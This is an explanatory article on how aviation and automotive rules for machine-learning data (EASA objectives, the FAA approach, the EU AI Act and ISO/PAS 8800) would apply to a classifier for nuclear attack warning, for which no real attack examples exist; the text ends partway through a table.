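# Representative datasets for nuclear attack warning when no real attack has been recorded

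## Nuclear attack warning, trained classifiers and the missing examples

Nuclear attack warning means detecting missiles soon after launch, working out where they are heading, and telling a country's leaders whether a nuclear attack is under way. The United States and Russia built systems for it during the Cold War and still run them around the clock with satellites, radars and crews. Much of the work is classifying the events that sensors register. Software or a person has to decide whether each event is a missile launch, a space launch, a forest fire or a sensor fault.

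Machine learning does this kind of sorting well when it has examples of every category, but a model meant to report a nuclear attack would have no real example of one. Safety rules for machine learning in aircraft and cars call for data that cover and resemble the conditions of use. Recorded warning data don't meet that standard because they include no attack. How much harm this does depends on which part of the warning job the model takes on.

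### The warning chain

The engines of a long-range ballistic missile burn for the first few minutes of flight, and their exhaust is hot enough for an infrared sensor to detect from tens of thousands of kilometres up. The American Space-Based Infrared System does this with six main satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits (Sodders, *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary*). Its predecessor, the Defense Support Program, launched its first satellite in 1970, and the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. Those older satellites detected Iraqi missile launches in 1991 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*), but they also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Because the sensors measure only heat, software and crews on the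 ground have to work out what produced it.

Once a missile rises above a radar's horizon, the radar measures its position and speed, and a computer can use these to project where it will come down. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The instruction lists large warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England.

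Each kind of sensor is used to check the other. The official term for this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is "dual phenomenology", which means using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Sunlight on cloud may cause a false detection in an infrared sensor, but it leaves no radar track. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner's *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025), the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the potential threat. Other sensors in orbit detect nuclear explosions and would settle most doubts, but only after a weapon had gone off.

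People then assess the data. The instruction that Hayes analyses divides the work into detection (picking out a launch from solar glare, aurora and interference), discrimination (using direction, location and similar features to separate launches that threaten US interests from those that do not) and notification of the command centres. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, is responsible for the assessment for North America. In an older account, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director calls sensor sites worldwide while the Pentagon's command centre opens a conference. The director then tells everyone on the line whether the launch threatens North America.

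A missile from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. If the president wants to respond before the attack lands, detection, assessment, briefing and the sending of orders must all fit within that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes of it. The early-warning team in Colorado had three minutes to decide whether a missile was real, according to a radio report from Ideastream Public Media (2017).

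A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by failing to report one that is (a missed attack). Lowering the threshold for an alert reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. According to Strategic Command's instruction, as quoted by Hayes, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but not brought to zero. Commanders in regional theatres, where missile flight times are short, have chosen speed and accepted more false reports. For strategic warning, the same instruction requires unambiguous reports because a president might act on them.

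### What a classifier learns from

A warning classifier is a trained model that sorts data from a missile-warning system into categories. The usual way to build one is supervised learning. Engineers collect examples, attach the correct category (the label) to each, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as they can. For an infrared event, the example might be a record of brightness, position and motion over ninety seconds, and the label "launch" or "not a launch". In symbols, take N examples x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N, and a model f with adjustable numbers θ. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes the average error smallest:

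(1/N) × Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Everything the model learns this way comes through the terms of that sum, and a category without examples contributes no terms.

Before they start, the engineers divide the examples into three sets. The training set is for fitting the model. The validation set is for tuning it, for example by choosing among versions of the model or setting the score above which it raises an alert. The test set is used only once the model is finished, to measure how it does on examples that played no part in building it. The engineers need separate sets because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, and because the top score among fifty versions compared on the validation set is partly luck. It is easy to break this separation by accident. If two satellites record the same launch, and one recording goes into the training set and the other into the test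 set, the test partly measures memorisation. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the data by launch rather than by recording.

### Two questions, one of them without examples

A hypothetical warning classifier takes in infrared events and radar tracks and puts out two scores between 0 and 1. The first score is for Question A, whether an infrared event is a missile launch. The second is for Question B, whether a set of one or more launches is a nuclear attack on the country being warned. The first task is launch detection and the second is attack assessment. The distinction between them applies to every real proposal to use machine learning for warning.

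| | Question A: launch detection | Question B: attack assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One infrared event, with its radar track if there is one | All launches in progress, with projected impact points |
| Recorded "yes" examples | Test flights and wartime missile firings | None |
| Recorded "no" examples | Fires, volcanoes, solar glare, sensor faults | Every set of launches so far |
| Source of the correct label | Radar tracks, announcements, wreckage | The absence of a nuclear attack afterwards |

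Question A has plenty of training data because countries keep launching missiles, both in tests and in regional wars, and infrared satellites have been observing launches for more than fifty years. Someone can usually confirm the correct label afterwards. Space rockets are harder to label because their exhaust looks much like a missile's, so whoever writes the labelling rules has to decide which class to put them in.

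Question B has no positive examples, because no country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another. The only nuclear attacks were on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when American aircraft dropped both bombs, about 25 years before the first Defense Support Program satellite reached orbit. A few states launched missiles with live nuclear warheads in the 1950s and 1960s, but those were weapons tests aimed at test areas, and they also predated those satellites. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that little data exists even from nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

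Having no recorded attacks is also worse than having a few. Every set of launches on record is labeled "no attack", so a model trained only on those labels has the smallest average error when it scores everything 0, including a thousand missiles coming over the pole. That model would have been right every day since 1970, which gives it a false alarm rate of 0 on the record. This rate is a real measurement, but it comes mostly from calm days and may not hold in a crisis. The missed-attack rate is the number of missed attacks divided by the number of attacks, which is 0/0 and stays undefined however many peacetime recordings are added.

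An attack would probably involve many launches at once, so counting launches and projecting where the missiles will land can help identify one. Impact points can be calculated from ballistics, test flights supply real examples, and the "discrimination" step in the Strategic Command instruction uses features of this sort. But neither the impact point nor the exhaust reveals whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead, and the impact point does not show whether anyone meant to launch it. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be effective at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

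In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system misread sunlight on clouds and reported five American missiles, which was a wrong answer to Question A. Messmer recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report, partly because the system was new and partly because an American attack with only five missiles seemed unlikely. The second reason is a judgment about Question B. It led to the right answer even though there was no recorded attack to base it on. A classifier with the rule "five missiles are too few" would have been right in 1983 but would miss a real attack with five missiles.

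### Machine learning in missile warning so far

Trained models have entered the chain at Question A. The best-documented case began as an entry in a Space Force staff competition. Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The winning team proposed False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, software that would sort real tracks from false ones by assessing dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. A proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks found that it could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman, the developer, gives the reduction as 70% on its *Ground Systems* page and describes the data as archived real and false tracks from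 the Space-Based Infrared System.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At a ratio of 1,200 to 1, 6,500 events a month would include about five real ones, but there were well over ten space launches a month in 2023, so the two numbers probably count different things. At the same ratio, a sample of 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones. The study may well have used a higher proportion of real events, but Sodders doesn't give the proportion. Discarding no real events is much stronger evidence if the study had 5,000 of them than if it had 83.

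In January 2024 the defence news outlet C4ISRNET reported that Northrop Grumman was refining the software for delivery in early 2025. John Stengel, a director at the company, said that the software would flag doubtful tracks and leave the decision to the operator, and that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appeared. The Space Force had planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes the project as it stood in 2024 and qualifies its benefits with "if successful".

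On 23 September 2025, the Space Force accepted new processing software for its infrared satellites, part of a ground system called FORGE. The developer, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says that the software detects stealthier threats sooner. In their own announcements, Space Systems Command and Space Operations Command mention accuracy and speed but not AI. So the public evidence that machine learning is now in service in American missile warning consists mostly of a contractor's claims. Those claims cover image processing and signal detection, which is Question A work. It is not public whether FORGE includes any of the false-track software.

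The Pentagon is seeking a system that goes further. The Defense Innovation Unit, its office for bringing in commercial technology, issued a solicitation for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", with a deadline of 24 September 2026. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, and send out alerts with confidence scores. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst who decides, to a human who supervises, or straight into an automated workflow.

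The stated task in Peck's account is to detect, characterise and attribute events, and Peck mentions no request for a judgement on whether a nuclear attack is under way. But combining intelligence reports with sensor tracks moves the software some way from Question A toward Question B, and the missing examples would make its confidence score hard to check. A score of 0.9 is informative if about nine in ten of the events that receive it turn out to be real. Engineers can check that for launches by counting, but not for nuclear attacks, because no real attack has been recorded.

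The other uses are only proposals. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine sensor data to reduce false positives and tell real warheads from decoys. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, and watching sensor readings for signs of a faulty instrument. Archived data exist to train models for both of Agahi's ideas. No government appears to have said publicly that it uses a trained model for Question B.

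US policy would put a person between such a model and any decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. This is a real safeguard when the operator can check the model's output, as when radar can confirm a doubtful track. It is weaker for Question B, because the crew has about three minutes and has never seen a nuclear attack either.

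## Writing the data requirements: what aviation rules ask for

Civil aviation regulators have already had to decide what data a trained model needs before people may depend on it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and aviation equipment in the EU, published detailed guidance in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper sets numbered objectives for the company seeking approval (the applicant) and suggests ways to meet many of them. EASA offers the objectives as a preview of future rules. They are not law, but EASA can apply them to individual projects until those rules exist.

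EASA's objectives cover models that assist a person (Level 1) or share a task with one (Level 2), and only models that stop learning before approval. The hypothetical warning classifier qualifies because it provides scores for a crew to use, and its engineers freeze it before use. Nobody would submit a nuclear warning system to EASA, but checking the classifier against each objective in order shows where the lack of recorded attacks causes problems and where it doesn't.

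### From tracing code to checking data

Aircraft software is normally approved through traceability. Engineers write down what the software must do, link each piece of code to a requirement, and test it against that requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that this process fails for a neural network because nobody can link one of its internal numbers to a requirement. The usual measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised a program also fails, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

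EASA instead asks for learning assurance, which is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must also reach a stated level of performance and handle new inputs. Because the model learns its behaviour from examples, a gap in the examples counts as a development error, much as a missing function would in ordinary software.

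### Defining the conditions of use

The applicant first describes how people will use the whole system and in what conditions. Under objective DA-03, the applicant then turns this description into an operational design domain (ODD) for the trained component, which states the ranges and combinations of conditions in which the component has to work. Each dimension of the ODD is called an operating parameter. For a camera that guides landings, the parameters might include altitude, time of day, and sensor properties such as contrast and vibration blur. If the model performs well enough in only some of the conditions the whole system faces, the ODD may be limited to those conditions.

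An ODD for the warning classifier might look like this (the ranges are invented):

| Operating parameter | Question A: launch detection | Question B: attack assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Launch region | Any land or sea area | Any land or sea area |
| Simultaneous launches | One event at a time | 1 to 1,000 |
| Missile type | Every type in service | Every type in service, in any mix |
| Background | All seasons, sun angles and cloud cover | The same |
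| Sensors available | One satellite or more, with or without radar | The same, including sudden loss of sensors |
| Interference | None to heavy jamming | None to heavy jamming |

Some combinations of values are impossible. For example, one submarine cannot launch three hundred missiles at once, because no submarine carries that many. EASA asks the applicant to record such dependencies between parameters and to identify "infeasible corner cases", where a corner case combines several unusual values. A large nuclear attack would be a corner case with unusual values in most rows of the table, including many launches, mixed missile types, jamming and failing sensors.

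The engineers have to decide here whether the ODD for Question B includes attacks. If it does, every later objective requires data on them. Leaving attacks out would make those objectives much easier to meet, but the classifier would then not be approved for use during an attack, which is what it was built for. EASA also expects the system to detect inputs outside its domain, so a classifier with a peacetime ODD should respond to a real attack by reporting that it cannot classify the input.

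Under DA-07, subject matter experts review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. Aviation experts can compare an ODD with decades of flight records, but experts on nuclear attack would have to rely on intelligence estimates and published doctrine. They might disagree about something as basic as the smallest attack worth including. EASA's guidance leaves open how to do this work. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner points out that regulators have set objectives for the ODD but issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for achieving them.

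### Writing data quality requirements

Under Objective DA-04, the applicant writes data quality requirements for all data used in training and testing. These cover at least the data's relevance to the intended use; their origin; the labelling process; format, accuracy and resolution; traceability through every processing step; protection against corruption; completeness and representativeness; and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. EASA suggests writing these requirements for each operating parameter, and adds timeliness, meaning confidence that the data apply to the period when the system will be used.

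A requirement such as "the data shall be realistic" is no use, because two reviewers could look at the same dataset and disagree about whether it complies. Each requirement needs a check that can fail. The following examples for the warning classifier are invented, as are their numbers:

| Subject | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Each recording carries the satellite, date and processing software | Each simulated attack carries the simulator version and the scenario's author |
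| Labels | Two analysts agree, using a radar track, an announcement or wreckage | A written definition of "attack" exists before anyone labels a scenario |
| Timeliness | Recordings come from sensors of a type still in service | Specialists review the scenarios each year against current arsenals |
| Completeness | At least 100 launches for each region and season | At least 100 attacks for each band of attack size |
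| Independence | No launch appears in two sets | No simulator or scenario author contributes to both training and test sets |

The timeliness requirement for Question A would already exclude a large part of the archive. The Defense Support Program satellites are out of service, so their decades of recordings come from a type of sensor that the classifier will never be used with. EASA lists a similar mismatch, between the cameras used in design and those used in operation, among the errors an applicant should look for. The engineers could keep the old recordings for training and leave them out of the test set, but they would have to document and justify that choice.

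The origin requirement is also difficult to meet, because a contractor may receive recordings that a military agency has already processed, without access to the raw sensor feed. When data comes from an outside supplier, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage as the origin, provided the applicant explains how the supplier managed the data up to that point. Secrecy could make that explanation hard to obtain.

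### Collecting, cleaning and labelling

Under DM-01, the applicant identifies sources and collects data to fit the ODD and the quality requirements, so these need to be defined first. A team with a large archive will be tempted to define the ODD from the data it already has. The data would then cover the ODD well, but only because any conditions missing from the archive would also be missing from the ODD.

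Cleaning the data can also introduce errors. EASA lets applicants keep, cap or remove outliers depending on the effect on the quality requirements, but it lists the removal of "presupposed outliers" as a source of error. In an archive of mostly single test launches, a wartime salvo of thirty missiles is an outlier. A script that removes it as a suspected processing fault would delete one of the recordings most like an attack.

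DM-02 deals with labels. The applicant writes and reviews the labelling rules, which people or software can then apply. An outside firm may do the labelling, but the applicant still sets the required quality. Outside evidence can settle most labels for Question A, but the "yes" labels for Question B would all belong to invented attacks, so each would record what the scenario's author had in mind. One author might call five missiles from an unauthorised launch an attack, while another might call them an accident. A model trained on their scenarios would learn whichever view the applicant wrote into the labelling rules.

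### Keeping the three sets apart

Under DM-06, the applicant divides the data into training, validation and test sets. Engineers use the test set to evaluate the trained model, and again after they convert the model into the software that will run in operation. For safety-related applications, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two sets. It might accept some overlap for low-criticality applications.

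EASA also warns that if engineers correct the data or the training settings after a test exposes a weakness, the test set may no longer be valid and the applicant may need a new, independent one. For Question A, a new test set means waiting for more launches or drawing on a reserve of recordings. For Question B, it means simulating new attacks, which may differ little from the old ones if the same team produces them with the same simulator.

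EASA's rule about shared data points does not prevent that problem. Two simulated attacks that differ only in their random numbers share no data points, yet any false assumption in the simulator affects both. If the simulator always has the enemy fire at missile silos first, the model can learn that pattern in training and score well on the test because of it. The invented independence requirement for Question B therefore separates simulators and authors too.

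EASA's guidance covers unsupervised learning, which uses no labels in training. The model would learn what ordinary days look like and flag departures from them. The test set still needs labels, however, and the engineer would have no real attack with which to check whether the model flags one.

### Completeness and representativeness

DM-07 has the applicant verify the data against the requirements throughout this work. Two of the properties to verify are easy to confuse.

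Completeness means that the dataset covers every part of the ODD specified in the requirements. EASA describes one way to check this, which is to divide the ODD into boxes, each a combination of parameter ranges, and count the examples in each box.

Data are representative when they have the same distribution as the inputs in real use. EASA describes such data as "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". The words in parentheses mean that an applicant needs each condition in its proper proportion, not equal numbers of every condition.

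A dataset can have either property without the other. Suppose the engineers sort 10,000 sets of launches by size and compare two ways of choosing them (the numbers are again invented):

| Simultaneous launches | Dataset that copies the record | Dataset with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,700 | 2,500 |
| 2 to 10 | 280 | 2,500 |
| 11 to 100 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0 | 2,500 |

The dataset that copies the record is representative of peacetime but incomplete, because its last row is empty. The dataset with equal shares has plenty of examples in every row, but large salvos make up a quarter of it, far more than in real life. A false alarm rate measured on it would be a poor guide to how often the crew would face a false alarm. EASA asks for attention to both completeness and representativeness in all three sets, so an applicant might test each row separately and then weight the results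 by how often each row occurs in use.

For Question B those weights don't exist. Simulation can fill the last row and make the dataset complete, at least by count, but it can't supply the right distribution. Nobody knows how often attacks of each size would happen, or what share of them would come with jamming or from submarines. EASA acknowledges a milder form of this problem in ordinary aviation. It lists getting reliable information about the distribution of phenomena in the ODD as one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness, and concludes from the MLEAP research project that applicants will need expert judgement case by case. It also advises them to settle the requirements for a statistical check before choosing the technique, so that they don't pick a method because it makes the data look good.

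### What EASA allows synthetic data to do

EASA accepts synthetic data, meaning data from a model or simulator. If a dataset is incomplete or unrepresentative, the applicant may gather more data, alter existing examples (by rotating or cropping images, for instance), or add synthetic data. EASA is stricter about the test set, which should ideally come from real data, with synthetic data as a complement where appropriate.

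EASA's example of an appropriate case for synthetic data is flight at or beyond the limits an aircraft can safely reach. Nuclear warning shares the problem that nobody can responsibly go out and make the recording. However, a flight simulator extends measured physics a little past the measurements. Simulating a missile's exhaust for Question A is similar, because engineers can compare the simulator with test flights. Question B depends on what a government would decide to fire, in what order and at which targets, and there are no nearby measurements of those decisions. Synthetic data would therefore complement the record for Question A but would have to supply every positive example for Question B.

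Even the test set may be entirely synthetic if the model being tested is a surrogate, meaning that it imitates a slower and more detailed model. Testing a surrogate against the detailed model is fair because the detailed model's output is the right answer by definition. A developer could claim the same exception by describing the warning classifier as a surrogate for an attack simulator. The test would then show whether the classifier agrees with the simulator, but not whether the simulator is right about attacks.

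### Confirming coverage and controlling versions

Near the end of the process, DM-08 has the applicant reassess the ODD, confirm that all three datasets meet their requirements, and check that the test set covers the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness. This review can finish only after the final software has passed its tests on the hardware it will run on, but EASA expects applicants to start it earlier.

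A reviewer of the warning classifier would find every attack in the test set marked as simulated. DM-08 does not make this an automatic failure. The applicant would have to argue that the coverage is sufficient, and the case for Question B would depend almost entirely on trust in the simulator.

Objective CM-01 puts the data under configuration control, which engineers also use for software versions. It covers the collected data, the three sets, and the tools that transformed them. If an analyst corrects forty labels in the test set, the result is a new version with a recorded reason, and the team has to consider whether the old test results are still valid. Years later, an investigator should be able to recover the exact data behind the model that was in use on a given day.

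EASA approves products, parts, equipment and systems, and datasets are controlled evidence for those approvals. EASA's process does not certify a dataset separately. Data that were good enough for one system may be wrong for another with different sensors or a wider operational design domain. A supplier could sell a well-documented set of simulated attacks, but no buyer could treat it as approved in advance for use in a warning system.

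### The limit on critical uses

Aviation assigns software a development assurance level according to the harm its failure could cause. The levels run from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe such as the loss of an aircraft, down to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Even with good data, EASA will initially refuse learned components that include items at level A or B, or at the equivalent top levels for air traffic systems, because it has little operational experience with the guidance and because methods for meeting some of the harder objectives at those levels don't exist yet. For unsupervised learning, it will accept nothing above level D. EASA says it will revisit these limits as experience grows.

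A false report of nuclear attack could contribute to starting a nuclear war, which is far worse than losing an aircraft. A classifier answering Question B would therefore probably rank at level A, unless a later step could be relied on to catch its errors. A lower level is easier to justify for Question A when radar can independently confirm or reject a launch. Having an operator present would not by itself justify a lower level for either question. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. Attack assessment would be a severe example of such operations.

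So a version of the classifier for Question B would probably fail EASA's test on both criticality and data. Solving the data problem would not remove the criticality objection.

### Where the European rules stand

EASA is turning the concept paper into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that responds to the EU's AI Act, according to EASA's consultation page. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that organisations will have to ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent the conditions of use, and lists traceability, independence and labelling among the requirements. It also says that the framework will limit criticality at first and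 rule out learning during operation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would attach this general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation.

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, took comments until 12 August, and still called it "proposed" in its September paper. In the announcement, EASA (2026) describes a wider scope that includes reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3), but mentions no change to the data objectives. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the proposal's opening chapters by the blogger mefby, reports that assurance still depends on the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data.

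The same guide describes a new idea called net safety benefit, under which an EASA board could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A warning classifier would have trouble qualifying, though its supporters might argue that it would prevent more false alarms than it caused. EASA's proposal excludes the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the argument would also need a missed-attack rate, which can't be estimated from a record with no real attacks.

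The industry standard meant to supply the methods is late. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is writing it under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), set a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development, and there seems to have been no public notice of its release since.

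The first version will leave out the hardest cases. The Air Current reports that this version will cover only frozen models from supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that it will cover only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for A or B. The industry's position on critical uses is therefore close to that of both regulators.

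### The American route and the cruise-level adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. A company proposes a function under the existing regulations. Where those don't fit, the company and the FAA agree on a method of compliance and record it in an "issue paper" for that project.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe the company's Recommended Cruise Level function as an early case. The function uses a compact neural network to suggest efficient altitudes to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins picked it because the stakes were low. It only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, and it sits at level D. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker sums up the company's approach as "We started small". Collins gave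 the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of how it collected and curated the training data, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on that basis, but it did not relax the level of assurance just because the network was only one part of a larger system.

The case shows that a regulator can accept a neural network under existing rules, but it offers little help with missing examples. The description suggests that Collins trained the network to reproduce the older algorithm. If so, its engineers could use that algorithm to compute the correct answer for any input and create examples for every part of the ODD, which no algorithm can do for nuclear attack.

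The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained model it wants evidence on. They include data completeness, which means that modelling data must cover the whole domain of valid inputs, as well as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in input. The list doesn't name representativeness, although an estimate of error in service would depend on it. The FAA's main worry about ED-324 is that it puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. For a warning classifier, the FAA's approach might be harder to satisfy, because a team could document an excellent process without data from a real attack but would lack evidence of how the finished model performs in one.

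Neither route has settled how to certify AI and machine learning components in general. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to do so with confidence.

### The AI Act and its military exclusion

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose. Developers must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. For aircraft, these duties apply through EASA's rules, which is one reason EASA issued NPA 2025-07.

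The qualifications leave room for judgement. A developer of an attack classifier could argue that its data are as complete as possible because no real attacks exist. That might be a fair reading of "best extent possible", but the developer would still have to defend the data as "sufficiently representative". Giving up machine learning would not always avoid the clause. According to a guide to Article 10 from the appliedAI Institute, paragraph 6 applies the data rules to the test sets of high-risk systems developed without training a model. An expert system that draws its own inferences from a body of knowledge about nuclear strategy would therefore need testing on attacks too. The clause would not cover a simple hand-written rule, such as reporting an attack whenever more than twenty missiles are heading for the country, because recital 12 of the Act excludes from its definition of AI any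 system that only carries out rules written by people.

Article 10, as quoted in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also calls for an examination of possible biases that could affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Nuclear warning could produce such a loop. An alert may lead one country to raise the readiness of its forces, and the other side may respond. The classifier would then receive sensor data that its own alert had helped change. A fixed archive of recordings would not capture this effect.

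None of this legally applies to a real nuclear warning system. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. EASA and the FAA regulate civil aviation, so they have no authority over a missile-warning centre. A defence ministry could adopt the objectives voluntarily. It could also keep the ODD, the written data requirements and the version control but drop the limit on criticality, and no civil regulator would have the authority to object.

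## Writing the data requirements: what automotive rules add

A self-driving car will meet situations that were not in its training data, and its maker has to show that it is still acceptably safe. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address this problem, one covering the AI in a vehicle and the data behind it, and the other covering hazards that arise when nothing has broken. They put more weight than EASA's objectives do on working out what harm a gap in the data could cause and on learning from the system once it is in use. Working out the harm from data gaps would also work for nuclear warning. Learning from use works for launch detection, but for attack assessment it can reveal only false alarms.

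### A dataset with its own life cycle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, requires each developer to argue, with evidence, that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe. It sets no fixed number of images or miles because, ISO explains, AI has too many uses in cars and changes too fast for detailed requirements.

The developer treats the dataset as a product with its own life cycle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. Engineers write requirements for the dataset, design it (deciding, for example, what to record and what to simulate), and then collect and label the data. Next they verify the dataset by checking it against the requirements, and validate it by checking that it suits its purpose. A set of 10,000 correctly labelled daytime images would pass verification if the only requirement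 was 10,000 labelled images, but it would fail validation if the car had to drive at night. Engineers then maintain the dataset for as long as the system is in use.

The engineers also carry out a safety analysis of the dataset. They look for gaps, find the cause of each one, and work out whether the gap could make the AI violate a safety requirement. If it could, they must add a dataset requirement that prevents the gap or limits its effect. EASA's completeness check would show the team which parts of the ODD have no examples, and this analysis would show what might happen if those parts stayed empty. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to unsupervised learning, so a team could not avoid the analysis by training without labels.

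### From a stop sign to a dataset

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example in January 2025, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It follows a camera-based stop sign detector from safety requirement to evidence.

The example starts with a limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this limit with the expected number of signs, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance. They conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

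The engineers then turn these requirements into a target for the model. Its mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position, must be at least 0.90. It must reach that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction. Five data requirements follow, and the team checks them against about 52,000 images from German roads:

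| Data requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed German signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Each box drawn around a sign contains all of it, including hidden parts | Trained the labellers and checked random samples |
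| Every type of sign has the same number of examples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| Every viable combination of conditions has examples | Added synthetic images because heavy rain was scarce |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing German signs does not add missing British ones. Merging the wildlife warnings balanced the dataset by changing the categories, which probably does little harm on a road. Similarly, merging "nuclear attack" with "large missile salvo" in the warning classifier would let engineers use wartime recordings as real examples of the new class, but its output would no longer answer Question B.

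People outside the development team build a separate verification set. They include difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light, and alter real images when they can't find suitable ones. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins notes that a finding like this may lead engineers to renegotiate the requirements so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. A car can slow down or hand over to a driver when the fog is too thick. Limiting a warning classifier to attacks of up to fifty missiles would be no use, because the attacker decides how many to launch.

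### Three dataset requirements for Question B

The stop-sign example depends on its first number, the permissible misses per 1,000 miles. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis behind such numbers to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. The problem is worse for Question B, since there seems to be no public figure for an acceptable rate of missed nuclear attacks.

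Suppose a government set one anyway, and required the classifier to report 99 of every 100 attacks within a minute. Three dataset requirements might follow (the numbers are invented):

| Requirement | Check | Can the team meet it? |
|---|---|---|
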